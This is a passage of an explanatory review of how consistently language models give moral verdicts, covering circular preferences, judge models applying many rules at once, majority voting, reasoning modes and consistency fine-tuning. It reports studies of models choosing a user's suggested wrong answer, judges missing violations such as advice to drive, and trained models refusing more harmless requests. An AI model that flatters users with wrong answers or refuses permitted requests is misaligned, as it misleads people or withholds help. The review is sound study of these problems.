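Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, are more optimistic about mixtures of rankings. They had seven open-weight models choose which of two people a runaway car should kill, using 50 characters from the Moral Machine. GPT-OSS-20B chose to kill a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to kill the old woman rather than the athlete. Inconsistencies like this persisted when the researchers held the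 wording and order fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. On the moral choices, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five.

This is compatible with the poor results for mixtures in the other study. Chawla and colleagues ask whether several rankings predict choices better than one, allowing for some purely random choices, while Wasson and colleagues ask whether a mixture can reproduce the probabilities exactly. A mixture can describe the choices better than a single ranking does and still get some of them wrong.

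*Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites an argument that transitivity must hold if each option has a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives. In ethics, the value sometimes does depend on them. Rescuing one stranger may be fine when the alternative is rescuing nobody, but wrong when rescuing two would be just as easy. A circular ranking that arises from such comparisons may be legitimate. This justification hardly applies to the descriptions of wrongdoing, because they are about unrelated acts by different people, and how wrong it is to whip a pony doesn't depend on whether the act is compared with something a coach did.

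The rankings of principles are less trustworthy than the transitivity results. Human raters had judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations in every group, so a model that puts physical care first may be responding only to severity. Differences in severity can't explain the circular judgments, because acts that differ in severity can still be ranked consistently.

Transitivity is a reasonable requirement. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which human moral judgments passed comparable tests, and *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* makes a similar claim about people's answers to a war dilemma.

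Newer models may choose more consistently. The five models answered without reasoning first, and it is still unknown whether reasoning would make their choices more transitive. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), larger models had fewer circular preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models and also found fewer circular preferences in the more capable ones. It found that models with a strong position bias were more likely to have them. These findings are not specifically about moral choices.

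### Rules judged alone and together

Companies increasingly write rules for how their models should behave, and they often use another model, called a judge model, to check whether an answer breaks them. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found that a judge's verdict on a rule depends on how many other rules are in the prompt.

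In one case, a tired parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old and wants a straight answer without a lecture about consulting doctors. The chatbot replies that it is generally considered safe for short-term use, gives a dose, and adds that it would probably try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, acting as the judge, first checked this reply against a single rule, "Provide information without giving regulated advice", and found a violation because the reply gave specific doses and a personal recommendation for a child. When the prompt contained that rule and 56 others, the same judge found no violations. Its reasoning mentioned a missing safety disclaimer but treated it as minor.

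The 57 rules are a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Six judge models checked 500 conversations against each rule separately and against all the rules together, and the researchers repeated every check five times. They scored a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. The score for the whole set should equal the highest score for any single rule, and a conversation counts as inconsistent if the two scores differ.

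With two randomly chosen rules, roughly 10% to 30% of conversations were inconsistent. With all 57, the figure was 40% to 80%, depending on the judge. Part of this growth may be simple arithmetic. If qᵢ is the probability that a judge finds a violation of rule i on its own, and the checks are independent, the probability of finding at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

Suppose a judge checks harmless replies against one rule at a time and wrongly finds a violation in 2% of the checks. It will flag 4% of the replies if there are two rules, and 68% if there are 57. If it then reads all 57 rules together and correctly finds no violation, it will look inconsistent on most of the replies.

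False alarms can't fully explain the changes in verdicts on individual rules. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when the judge saw all 57 rules instead of one, and almost all of these rates were lower. Many of the largest differences were in rules about style, such as "Be warm", but some involved safety. In one conversation, a passenger who felt "a bit buzzed" asked whether to take over driving from her much drunker husband, and the chatbot told her to do so. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this reply broke the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour when it saw only that rule, but not when it saw all 57.

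The study has no correct verdicts to compare with, so it can't show whether a long list of rules distracts a judge from a real violation or a single rule prompts it to look too hard for one. In another case, a chatbot suggested that someone who felt unreal try harmless physical tests and lightly touch the back of their throat. Gemma-4-31B, checking only the rule about preventing imminent harm, went back and forth at length before finding a violation.

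### Prompting and training the judge

One possible remedy is to make the judge go through the rules one by one before it gives an overall verdict. Liao and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that encouraged this and one that required a written verdict on every rule. Requiring written verdicts reduced inconsistency for three judges but increased it for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5. Under this requirement, each judge's overall verdict almost always matched its written verdicts on the rules. The judges could therefore combine their verdicts correctly, but they judged individual rules differently than when they saw each rule alone.

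Training helped more, reducing inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5% on conversations not used in training. The researchers trained Gemma-4-31B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that draws several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score better than the others. The reward was the probability that the verdict on the full set matched the one implied by the original model's separate judgments.

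The model did not reach this score by always giving the same answer or by changing many of its judgments of single rules, though either could have produced it. It still used all three possible answers, and only 3.7% of its judgments of single rules changed, compared with 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set. It also reasoned for longer about the full set, averaging 2,200 tokens instead of 1,600.

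However, this training makes the judge more consistent without necessarily making it more accurate. If the separate judgments contain false alarms, the judge learns to repeat them in its overall verdict. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that training the separate judgments to match the full verdict would have been equally valid. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used separate judgments as the target. They trained each judge to assess several criteria together as it would assess them one at a time, and report better consistency across several model families. A developer should have people check a sample of the disputed cases before choosing which judgments to use as the target.

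### When one rule may override another

Under the test, breaking any one rule counts as breaking the whole set, but lawyers don't always read rules that way. Liao and colleagues cite the legal principles that a text should be read as a whole and that its provisions should be made compatible where possible. The drunk-driving case might qualify as an exception, since the 57 rules include one about preventing imminent harm, although calling for help would probably have been safer than having the passenger drive. But GPT-OSS-120B described the advice as encouraging safe behaviour, without arguing that one rule outweighed another. In the melatonin case, too, the judge's published reasoning includes no rule that would excuse the advice. A judge making a legitimate exception should identify the overriding rule and make the same exception in other cases where those two rules conflict.

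The original Model Spec ranks its rules in five levels, with higher ones overriding lower ones. Liao and colleagues added these levels to the prompt, which reduced inconsistency for three judges, increased it for two and made no clear difference for the sixth. They then stopped counting missed violations of rules below the top level, but still counted violations that no separate judgment supported. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of conversations. Higher rules overriding lower ones therefore can't explain all of the disagreement, although the 20 top-level rules may also conflict with one another.

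Some of the inconsistency comes from unclear rules. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* examined 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of them, judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations.

Liao and colleagues therefore also tried changing the rules but not the judge. In their system, RuleForge, one AI agent rewrites the rules to make them less ambiguous, and another searches for conversations that are still hard to judge. They ran it ten times and kept the two revised sets of rules with the highest training scores. With these sets, 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, while about 4% went from consistent to inconsistent. Both sets added an explicit order of priority and exempted certain situations from some rules. An exemption can improve consistency just by leaving fewer rules to break, so the researchers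 advise having people check that the revised rules still serve their purpose.

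## Voting over repeated answers and reasoning before the verdict

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can ask it the same question several times and keep the most common answer, or have it reason before it answers. Both methods have worked well on questions with an answer key, which moral questions rarely have.

### How self-consistency sampling works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a voting method for arithmetic, commonsense and similar tasks. Self-consistency sampling has three steps:

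1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. Wang and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the format.
2. Sample several complete responses to that one prompt, at a temperature high enough for the reasoning to vary.
3. Extract the final answer from each response, ignore the reasoning, and keep the most common answer.

In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and Google's PaLM model had to find the distance between the stops. When it took the most probable token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

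Voting helps when a model's mistakes are spread over many different answers, so that the correct answer is still the most common one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 25, in 40% of its responses and each of six wrong answers in 10%. It is wrong more often than right, but a vote over 40 responses will nearly always return 25. On a set of grade-school maths problems, voting over 40 responses raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues advise starting with five or ten responses, which gives most of the gain.

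When there are only two possible verdicts, all mistaken responses give the same one. If telling the sister is acceptable, every mistake is a vote for "wrong", so "acceptable" wins only if the model gives that verdict more than half the time.

### What a vote estimates

As the number of responses grows, the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of questions whose most frequent answer is correct. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that on 6.6% of a set of maths problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once but a more common wrong answer won the vote.

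Voting can reduce accuracy on most questions even when average accuracy rises. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer 198 graduate-level science questions at least 64 times each. A vote over 64 responses was less likely to be correct than a single response on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy improved greatly on a few questions. Stronger models would probably do better, but identifying the questions that got worse would still require an answer key.

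A large majority isn't a reliable sign of a correct answer either. Wang and colleagues found that larger majorities were right more often on maths problems, and suggested using majority size to measure confidence. In Bahuguna's tests, the majority answers with the most agreement were right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. Llama did better on the questions where its responses agreed least.

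In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) tried to improve on simple vote counting. They divided 128 responses into 16 groups of eight, and a group whose members disagreed passed much of its weight to groups with similar reasoning. Accuracy on 12,032 exam questions rose from 40.7% to 42.2%. Among the harder questions, the new method was right and the plain vote wrong 366 times, and the reverse happened 185 times. Nobody could make that count for moral cases, so overturning the majority might as easily make the verdict worse.

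Without an answer key, a vote estimates the model's most frequent verdict on one prompt. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) work out how to certify a model's most frequent answer. They call this "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness" and show that the number of responses needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two leading answers. A 51–49 split has a tenth of the gap of a 60–40 split, so it takes about a hundred times as many responses.

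To identify a model's most common answer with 95% confidence, the stopping rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) needs at least 53 responses, even when they all agree. By its formula, a 60–40 split would take roughly 2,100. With the same split, a fixed-size vote of about 70 responses would return the most common answer roughly 95% of the time, but a tester would have to know the split in advance to choose that number.

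### Voting widens the gap between wordings

The hypothetical model from the nurse case approves of telling the sister 60% of the time when the question is "Is it acceptable?" and 40% of the time when it is "Is it wrong?" If p is the chance of approval in one response, the chance that a majority of 15 responses approves is:

P = Σ C(15, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to 15

C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 15 responses approve.

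| Responses in each vote | Approves under "acceptable" | Approves under "wrong" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 15 | 79% | 21% | 57 points |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 96 points |

Voting makes the verdict on each wording steadier, but verdicts on the two wordings disagree more often. With 15 responses per vote, two votes on the same wording disagree 34% of the time, compared with 48% for single responses. Votes on the two wordings disagree 66% of the time, up from 52%. A tester who only repeated the same prompt would see an improvement and miss the increased disagreement between wordings.

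Voting over repeated answers affects consistency in much the same way as lowering the temperature. In the SaGE experiment, lowering the temperature made answers more consistent when the same question was repeated, but not when it was paraphrased.

Voting can also make verdicts on different cases less consistent with each other. The model described earlier switches at random among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, so its majority verdicts form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). If a tester takes one response for each pair, the three judgments form a circle a third of the time. If the tester takes the majority of 15 responses for each pair, they form a circle about 76% of the time.

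A user who sees only the winning verdict can't tell an 8–7 vote from a unanimous one. The explanation shown with the verdict is also a problem, because it must come from one response, and others may have reached the same verdict for incompatible reasons.

### Pooling responses to different wordings

A tester can instead spread the same number of responses over several wordings, or over several models. Each choice removes a different source of variation and hides something else:

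| Source of the responses | What pooling reduces | What the pooled result can hide | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Random variation | The split, and any effect of the wording | One model call per response |
| Paraphrases and reversed orders | Random variation, and wording effects that cancel | Which wording led to which verdict | The same calls, plus writing and checking the variants |
| Several models | Random variation, and the quirks of any one model | Disagreement between models, and errors they share | Access to every model, and a different price for each |

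In the nurse case, pooling equal numbers of responses to both wordings gives an average approval rate of 50%. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, give a formula that shows why this can work better than asking one question more often. Their subject is robots that follow written instructions, but the arithmetic applies to any average of K responses:

expected squared error = (average bias)² + noise/K

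Bias is how far a wording shifts the average response from the target, and noise is the variance of a single response. If approval is scored as 1 and disapproval as 0, and the hypothetical model's underlying leaning is 0.5, the "acceptable" wording has a bias of +0.1, the "wrong" wording has a bias of −0.1, and the noise is 0.24 for each. With 16 responses to the first wording, the expected squared error is 0.010 from the squared bias plus 0.015 from the noise divided by 16. With eight responses to each wording, the biases cancel and only the 0.015 remains. More responses would shrink the 0.015 in either design, but the 0.010 would remain if only the first wording were used.

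The biases cancel here because the example is symmetrical, but they mostly didn't cancel in Li, Tan and colleagues' experiments. One robot-control model, trained on a single fixed instruction for each task, succeeded 85.6% of the time with that instruction and 47.6% with a paraphrase. Sampling four actions for one paraphrase and executing the one closest to the others raised success to 58.0%. Applying the same procedure to three different paraphrases gave 53.2%, which was not clearly better than using one, because the paraphrases shared a bias that pooling couldn't remove.

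A moral test can have the same problem. If a model favors the word "no", pooling ten paraphrases of "Is it acceptable?" doesn't remove the bias, because "no" means disapproval in all ten. The wordings should therefore come in pairs in which "yes" has opposite meanings, and each order of the options should appear equally often, as in Huang's balanced forms.

Someone also has to check that the variants still describe the same case. One of the robot study's authors judged that 78 of 240 paraphrases had changed the task, although a language model had approved all of them.

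Voting over answers to different prompts may improve accuracy less than voting over repeated answers to one prompt. In Wang and colleagues' maths tests, an older Google model scored 17.1% with one response, 27.7% with a vote over 40 responses to the same prompt, and 19.2% with a vote over 40 orderings of the worked examples, with one response to each. But Wang and colleagues were trying to find correct answers, and a method that finds more of them may still leave moral verdicts dependent on wording.

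When pooled responses are near 50%, a further vote would only pick a side at random. It is more honest to report that the responses are divided and give the share for each wording. The separate shares matter because a model that answers "yes" to everything also averages 50%, whatever its view of the nurse.

The pooled share is also imprecise when it comes from few responses. In the nurse case, it would typically fall within about 12 points of 50% with 16 responses, and within about 5 points with 100. When the vote is close, a chatbot could give the user the main argument on each side and say which facts would decide between them, instead of presenting the winner as its settled judgment.

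### Pooling several models

Models may have different biases, so combining their judgments could cancel some of them out. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined the judgments of four or five older models on 42,501 Reddit dilemmas. Each model scored each dilemma from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable) under five moral theories.

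The method assumes that every combination of dilemma and theory has a hidden label, acceptable or not. It starts with a guess about the scores that each model typically gives to acceptable and unacceptable acts. It uses these typical scores to estimate the probability of each label, then uses the probabilities to revise the typical scores, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Models whose scores separate the two labels sharply have more influence on the result.

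To test this, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that scored every dilemma 0 or 1 at random. Under plain averaging, the fake model's scores matched the consensus more closely than any real model's did. Real models tend to give middling scores, so an extreme score can decide the result. If four models score an act at 0.6 and the fake one scores it at 0, the average is 0.48 and the verdict is no longer "acceptable". The fake model had little influence under the weighted method. But a simple majority vote would also keep the verdict "acceptable" in this example, by four to one, and the researchers compared their method only with averaging.

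The weights measure how well a model fits the consensus, which the models produced. If most of them make the same mistake, a model that avoids it will look unreliable. Yuan and colleagues accept this limit and write that their framework "emphasizes coherence over correctness". On 400 dilemmas, the combined verdict matched human annotators 56% of the time when both judged by duty-based ethics and 61% when both judged by utilitarianism. On the cases that annotators found clearest, agreement rose to 68% and 78%. The annotators weren't experts, and their judgments don't establish which verdicts are correct, but the comparison gives little reason to defer to the panel in hard cases.

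In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether models reproduce the spread of human opinion. They compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from ten models with the share among Reddit commenters on 1,618 dilemmas. The best single models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of all ten differed by 22. Where commenters were most evenly divided, the panel was off by about 30 points. So when people split 50–50, the panel would typically split about 80–20, usually in favour of "acceptable".

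The panel's advantage was small, perhaps because the models tend to miss the same considerations. Russo and colleagues also counted the values that appeared in explanations, such as autonomy and care. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the mentions in the models' explanations, but only 35.2% in the human ones. Ten models that rely on the same few values don't provide ten independent opinions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judges would be.

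### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning could help in a way that voting can't, if working through the facts makes the verdict depend less on the wording. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested this in April 2026 with five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each answered 100 moral scenarios three times in an "instant" mode, with reasoning off or at its minimum, and three times in a "thinking" mode. The same model ran in both modes, so differences in training can't explain a change between them.

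Ten of the scenarios appeared in two wordings. In both modes, every model gave the same verdict on nine or ten of the ten pairs. Madur concludes that these models are highly robust to paraphrase, but ten pairs are too few to show that. A model that changes its verdict on 20% of pairs would still give consistent verdicts on nine or ten of them 38% of the time. With thinking on, Claude and DeepSeek went from ten consistent pairs to nine, and the other three models didn't change. The reasoning models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit study, which used harder cases and larger changes to the question, remained unstable.

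Another ten scenarios came in three versions that differed in a demographic detail, such as race, religion or age. With thinking mode on, the number of inconsistent sets fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and stayed at one for Claude and Gemini. Madur calls the reduction substantial and recommends thinking mode where fairness matters. The drop is encouraging, but it amounts to only four sets across three models. Some details, such as a criminal record, might also sometimes be relevant to the right verdict.

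Thinking also seemed to bring the models closer together. On the 21 scenarios where they disagreed in instant mode, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed, and with thinking the average rose to 6.7. But Madur selected these scenarios because of that disagreement, some of which was probably chance and would have shrunk in a second instant run too. On the other 79 scenarios, all the models agreed in instant mode, so agreement could only fall, as it did on four of them. A second instant run would have shown how much of the change to attribute to reasoning, and it would have cost little, since the entire experiment cost about $30.

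Thinking changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. It more often changed the ethical theory that a model named as the basis for its verdict, on 9% to 19% of scenarios. These differences between models are hard to interpret because the amount of thinking varied so much. Claude averaged 33 tokens of it per response, about a sentence or two, while Qwen averaged 2,639.

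Huang found the same uneven effect of reasoning on response-form bias in two more models. With reasoning at its maximum setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias toward the last option fell from 0.13 to 0.02, but its bias toward an answer word persisted. GPT-5.4-mini's apparent bias toward "yes" rose from 0.01 to 0.19 as reasoning increased, then fell to 0.11 at the next setting.

Reasoning can also make a model's uncertainty harder to detect. Without reasoning, a tester can sometimes estimate that uncertainty from the probabilities of the answer tokens. Bahuguna measured these probabilities after Qwen2.5-7B had written out its reasoning on the science questions. Even when a response disagreed with the model's majority answer, the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times as probable as the next most likely one. The reasoning had already determined the answer before the model stated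 it. If moral reasoning works the same way, a tester has to sample the reasoning and answer together repeatedly to find out whether the verdict varies.

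## Fine-tuning a model to treat equivalent prompts alike

Voting leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't help a user who asks only once. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and can make each answer depend less on the prompt's wording. Developers usually write many pairs of prompts that should receive the same answer, then train the model until its answers to the two prompts in each pair match.

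### The consistency loss

Training needs a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's behaviour gets closer to what the developer wants. For consistency, the loss is a distance D between the model's outputs on two versions of a prompt, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = D( P(verdict | version 1), P(verdict | version 2) )

A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes drawn from another. Its value depends on which set comes first, so developers who want to treat both versions equally add the two directions together. If the model approves with probability p under one wording and q under the other, the sum is:

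(p − q) × [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))]

In the nurse case, p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.81, or about 0.16 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If training moved the approval rates to 55% and 45%, the loss would fall to 0.04. It reaches zero when the two rates are equal.

The loss has to compare verdicts rather than words, because "yes" expresses opposite verdicts under the two wordings. The hypothetical model answers "yes" 60% of the time under both, so a loss computed on "yes" and "no" would already be zero, and training with it would preserve the contradiction. The developer must either convert the answers into verdicts or require answers that mean the same thing under both questions, such as "telling is acceptable" and "telling is wrong".

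### Agreeing on any answer at all

The loss is zero whenever the model approves an act at the same rate under both wordings, whether that rate is 10%, 50% or 90%. It is also zero for a model that approves every act. The loss therefore doesn't determine which verdict the model gives, and training can end in collapse, where the model gives the same answer in every case.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, had this problem with MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. For one chest X-ray, the model gave a strong "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" and a weak "no" to "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same. They fine-tuned it on pairs of paraphrases, using half the symmetric sum as the loss, so the nurse pair would have a loss of 0.08. Before finishing its first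 pass through the data, the model was answering "Yes" to every question regardless of the image, and its accuracy had dropped to chance.

They prevented the collapse by adding a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, with the same weight as the consistency term. After training on 500 pairs, the flip rate on 158 test questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, or three fewer correct answers. On 250 questions about X-rays from a different collection, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8%.

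However, their main results compare the trained model only with the untrained one. A model that learns the correct answer to both phrasings becomes consistent without any consistency term, so it's unclear how much that term contributed. A model trained on correct answers alone would have been a useful comparison.

Pairing opposite wordings of a moral question would keep the model from collapsing into answering "yes" to everything. Answering "yes" to both "Is it acceptable?" and "Is it wrong?" gives opposite verdicts, so the loss would be very large. But a model that approves of every action would still have a loss of zero. To prevent that, the training set also needs pairs of cases that should get different verdicts, such as the nurse telling the sister and the nurse telling a curious neighbour.

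### When agreement raises accuracy

Rewarding agreement doesn't always cause a collapse. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) studies systems that look up documents before a language model answers. The researchers sampled several answers to each of several paraphrases of a question, then rewarded each answer by its average word overlap with the answers to the other paraphrases. They trained the model with a version of GRPO, which Liao and colleagues also used to train their judge model.

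In one run, the share of trivia questions that Qwen-2.5-3B answered exactly right rose from 42.0% to 51.5%, even though the reward contained no information about the correct answers. Adding a reward for correct answers raised the share to 60.0%. Llama-3.1-8B, also trained without correct answers, improved from 74% to 78% on one set of open-ended questions and fell from 61% to 59% on another. Its consistency improved on both sets.

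The researchers suggest that correct answers recur across paraphrases more often than invented ones, so rewarding agreement favours the correct ones. Like voting, this helps most when mistakes are scattered over many different answers, as in trivia. A yes/no question about an X-ray has only one wrong answer, as does a moral question with two possible verdicts. In these cases, rewarding agreement favours the correct answer only if the model already gives it more than half the time. The trivia result is therefore a poor guide to how the training would affect moral verdicts.

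On open-ended questions, the researchers also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. This penalty makes a collapse less likely, but in a moral setting it would also tend to preserve any biases the model started with.

Two details of the method would need changing for moral questions. Shared words are a bad measure of moral agreement, because "telling the sister is acceptable" and "telling the sister is not acceptable" differ by only one word. The model that paraphrased the short-answer questions also relied on an answer key. Without the correct answer, it turned a question about someone's nationality into one about their ethnic background. On one dataset, accuracy was 37.0% on the original questions, 36.4% on paraphrases written with the answer, and 27.4% on paraphrases written without it. Writers of moral paraphrases have no answer key, so they need a list of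 the facts that bear on the verdict.

The paper argues that a consistently wrong model is better than an inconsistently wrong one because it is more predictable. That is debatable for advice, since a user who asks twice and gets opposite answers at least learns not to trust either. The paper also warns that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative.

### Three ways to train toward a clean prompt

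Another way to prevent collapse is to fix the target answer for each pair of prompts. The developer records the model's answer to a clean prompt before fine-tuning, then trains the model to give the same answer to an altered prompt, which adds something that shouldn't matter. Because these target answers differ from question to question, the model can't reach a low loss by giving one answer to everything.

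*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods of this kind. In its sycophancy data, the clean prompt is a multiple-choice question such as "What is 2+2?", and the altered prompt adds that the user likes a particular wrong answer.

Bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the model's text. The model answers the clean prompt, the developer saves that answer, and training then makes the same answer more likely after the altered prompt. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the saved answer, the loss is:

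loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | altered prompt, earlier tokens of y)

Suppose a developer treats "Is it acceptable?" as the clean prompt in the nurse case and saves many answers to it. About 60% of them will approve of telling the sister, and the loss is lowest when the model also approves 60% of the time under "Is it wrong?". If the developer saves only one answer, there is a 40% chance that it condemns telling her, and training will then push the model toward its less common verdict.

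Activation consistency training works on the model's internal state instead. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The method trains the activations on the altered prompt to match those that the original model had on the clean one:

loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(altered) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model in training, and h₀ for the fixed activations of the original model. Matching activations on all the tokens made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues matched them only on the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

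This makes the method unsuitable for some moral rewordings. "Is it acceptable for the nurse to tell?" and "Is it wrong for the nurse to tell?" are identical after the third word. A model with the same activations on those shared words would tend to answer both questions with the same word, which gives opposite verdicts. The method is better suited to prompts that add an opinion or an irrelevant detail before the question, because the correct answer word stays the same. If a narrator retells the whole story, the two prompts may share only the closing instructions.

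Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that training on a fixed set of saved answers leads a model to memorise their surface form. In their method, the model in training (the student) answers the altered prompt afresh at every step. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) reads the clean prompt and scores each token of the student's answer:

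δₜ = log P_student(yₜ | altered prompt, earlier tokens) − log P_teacher(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

A positive δ means that the student is more likely than the teacher to produce the token, and training makes such tokens rarer. The method is called on-policy because the student learns from the answers it currently gives. Suppose the altered prompt is "Is it wrong?" and the student must reply with a single verdict word. The student produces "acceptable" with probability 0.4 and the teacher with probability 0.6, so δ is −0.41 for "acceptable" and +0.41 for "wrong". Training raises the student's probability of "acceptable" until it also reaches 0.6.

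### How well they reduce sycophancy

The table shows the results of Irpan and colleagues. "Resists" is the share of exam questions on which the model did not choose the wrong answer the user suggested. "Accuracy" is the share of the same questions it answered correctly when the user suggested nothing.

| Model | Resists: before | Bias-augmented | Activation | Accuracy: before | Bias-augmented | Activation |
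|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods made the four Gemma models 10 to 15 points more resistant, mostly without reducing their accuracy. The gains for Gemini were much smaller. Activation training improved its resistance by only 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points.

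Using the model's own saved answers mattered. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 instead, Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and GPT-OSS-20B on 14,222 pairs of exam questions and tested them on 6,000 others. On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training (ranging across models from 10.9% to 18.1%), 11.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on saved answers (6.7% to 12.9%), and 8.1% after on-policy training (6.7% to 8.6%). At least one of the paper's figures is probably wrong, because the last two averages are too high for their ranges. For example, if one model scored 6.7% and neither of the others exceeded 12.9%, the average could be at most about 10.8%.

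Some of those wrong choices were ordinary mistakes unrelated to the user's suggestion, so Han and colleagues also subtracted how often each model chose the same wrong answer when nobody had suggested it. The remaining rate was 1% to 3% after on-policy training, about half the rate after ordinary fine-tuning and a quarter of the original rate. Ordinary fine-tuning also lowered GPT-OSS-20B's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original.

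The trained models gave the same answer to both versions of a question at least 88% of the time. Without a noise floor, it is impossible to tell how many of the remaining disagreements came from random sampling.

Both teams also trained models to refuse disguised harmful requests. All of these methods made such attacks less successful, but the trained models sometimes refused more harmless requests too.

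Training on one kind of alteration can improve or worsen a model's response to another. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, by Gautam, Shah and colleagues, compares the text and activation methods with training on two other internal targets, one of them the model's attention (how much weight it gives each earlier token). Bias-augmented training against disguised harmful requests also reduced sycophancy. But when they used the same method to keep a model calm after repeated rejections, the model became worse at refusing harmful requests, probably because it had learned to stay engaged. The abstract concludes that consistency training helps only when the target suits the failure. A model trained on reworded dilemmas may therefore still be inconsistent when the options are reversed or the narrator changes.

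### Choosing the target chooses the verdict

These methods need a clean prompt whose answer the developer trusts. Irpan and colleagues warn that the methods can otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, and Han and colleagues note that the training signal is only as good as the teacher's behaviour on the clean prompt. For factual questions, a developer can check the answers to clean prompts against a key and drop the wrong ones.

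Some moral prompts have a natural clean version. When two flatmates each describe their quarrel, a neutral third-person account is a reasonable target for both stories. But "Is it acceptable?" and "Is it wrong?" are equally good candidates for the clean version. If the developer picks the first, the model will end up approving of telling the sister 60% of the time under both wordings, whereas picking the second will make that 40% and reverse the majority verdict.

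| Target for both wordings | Approval after training | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to "Is it acceptable?" | 60% | This wording is the fair one |
| The answer to "Is it wrong?" | 40% | This wording is the fair one |
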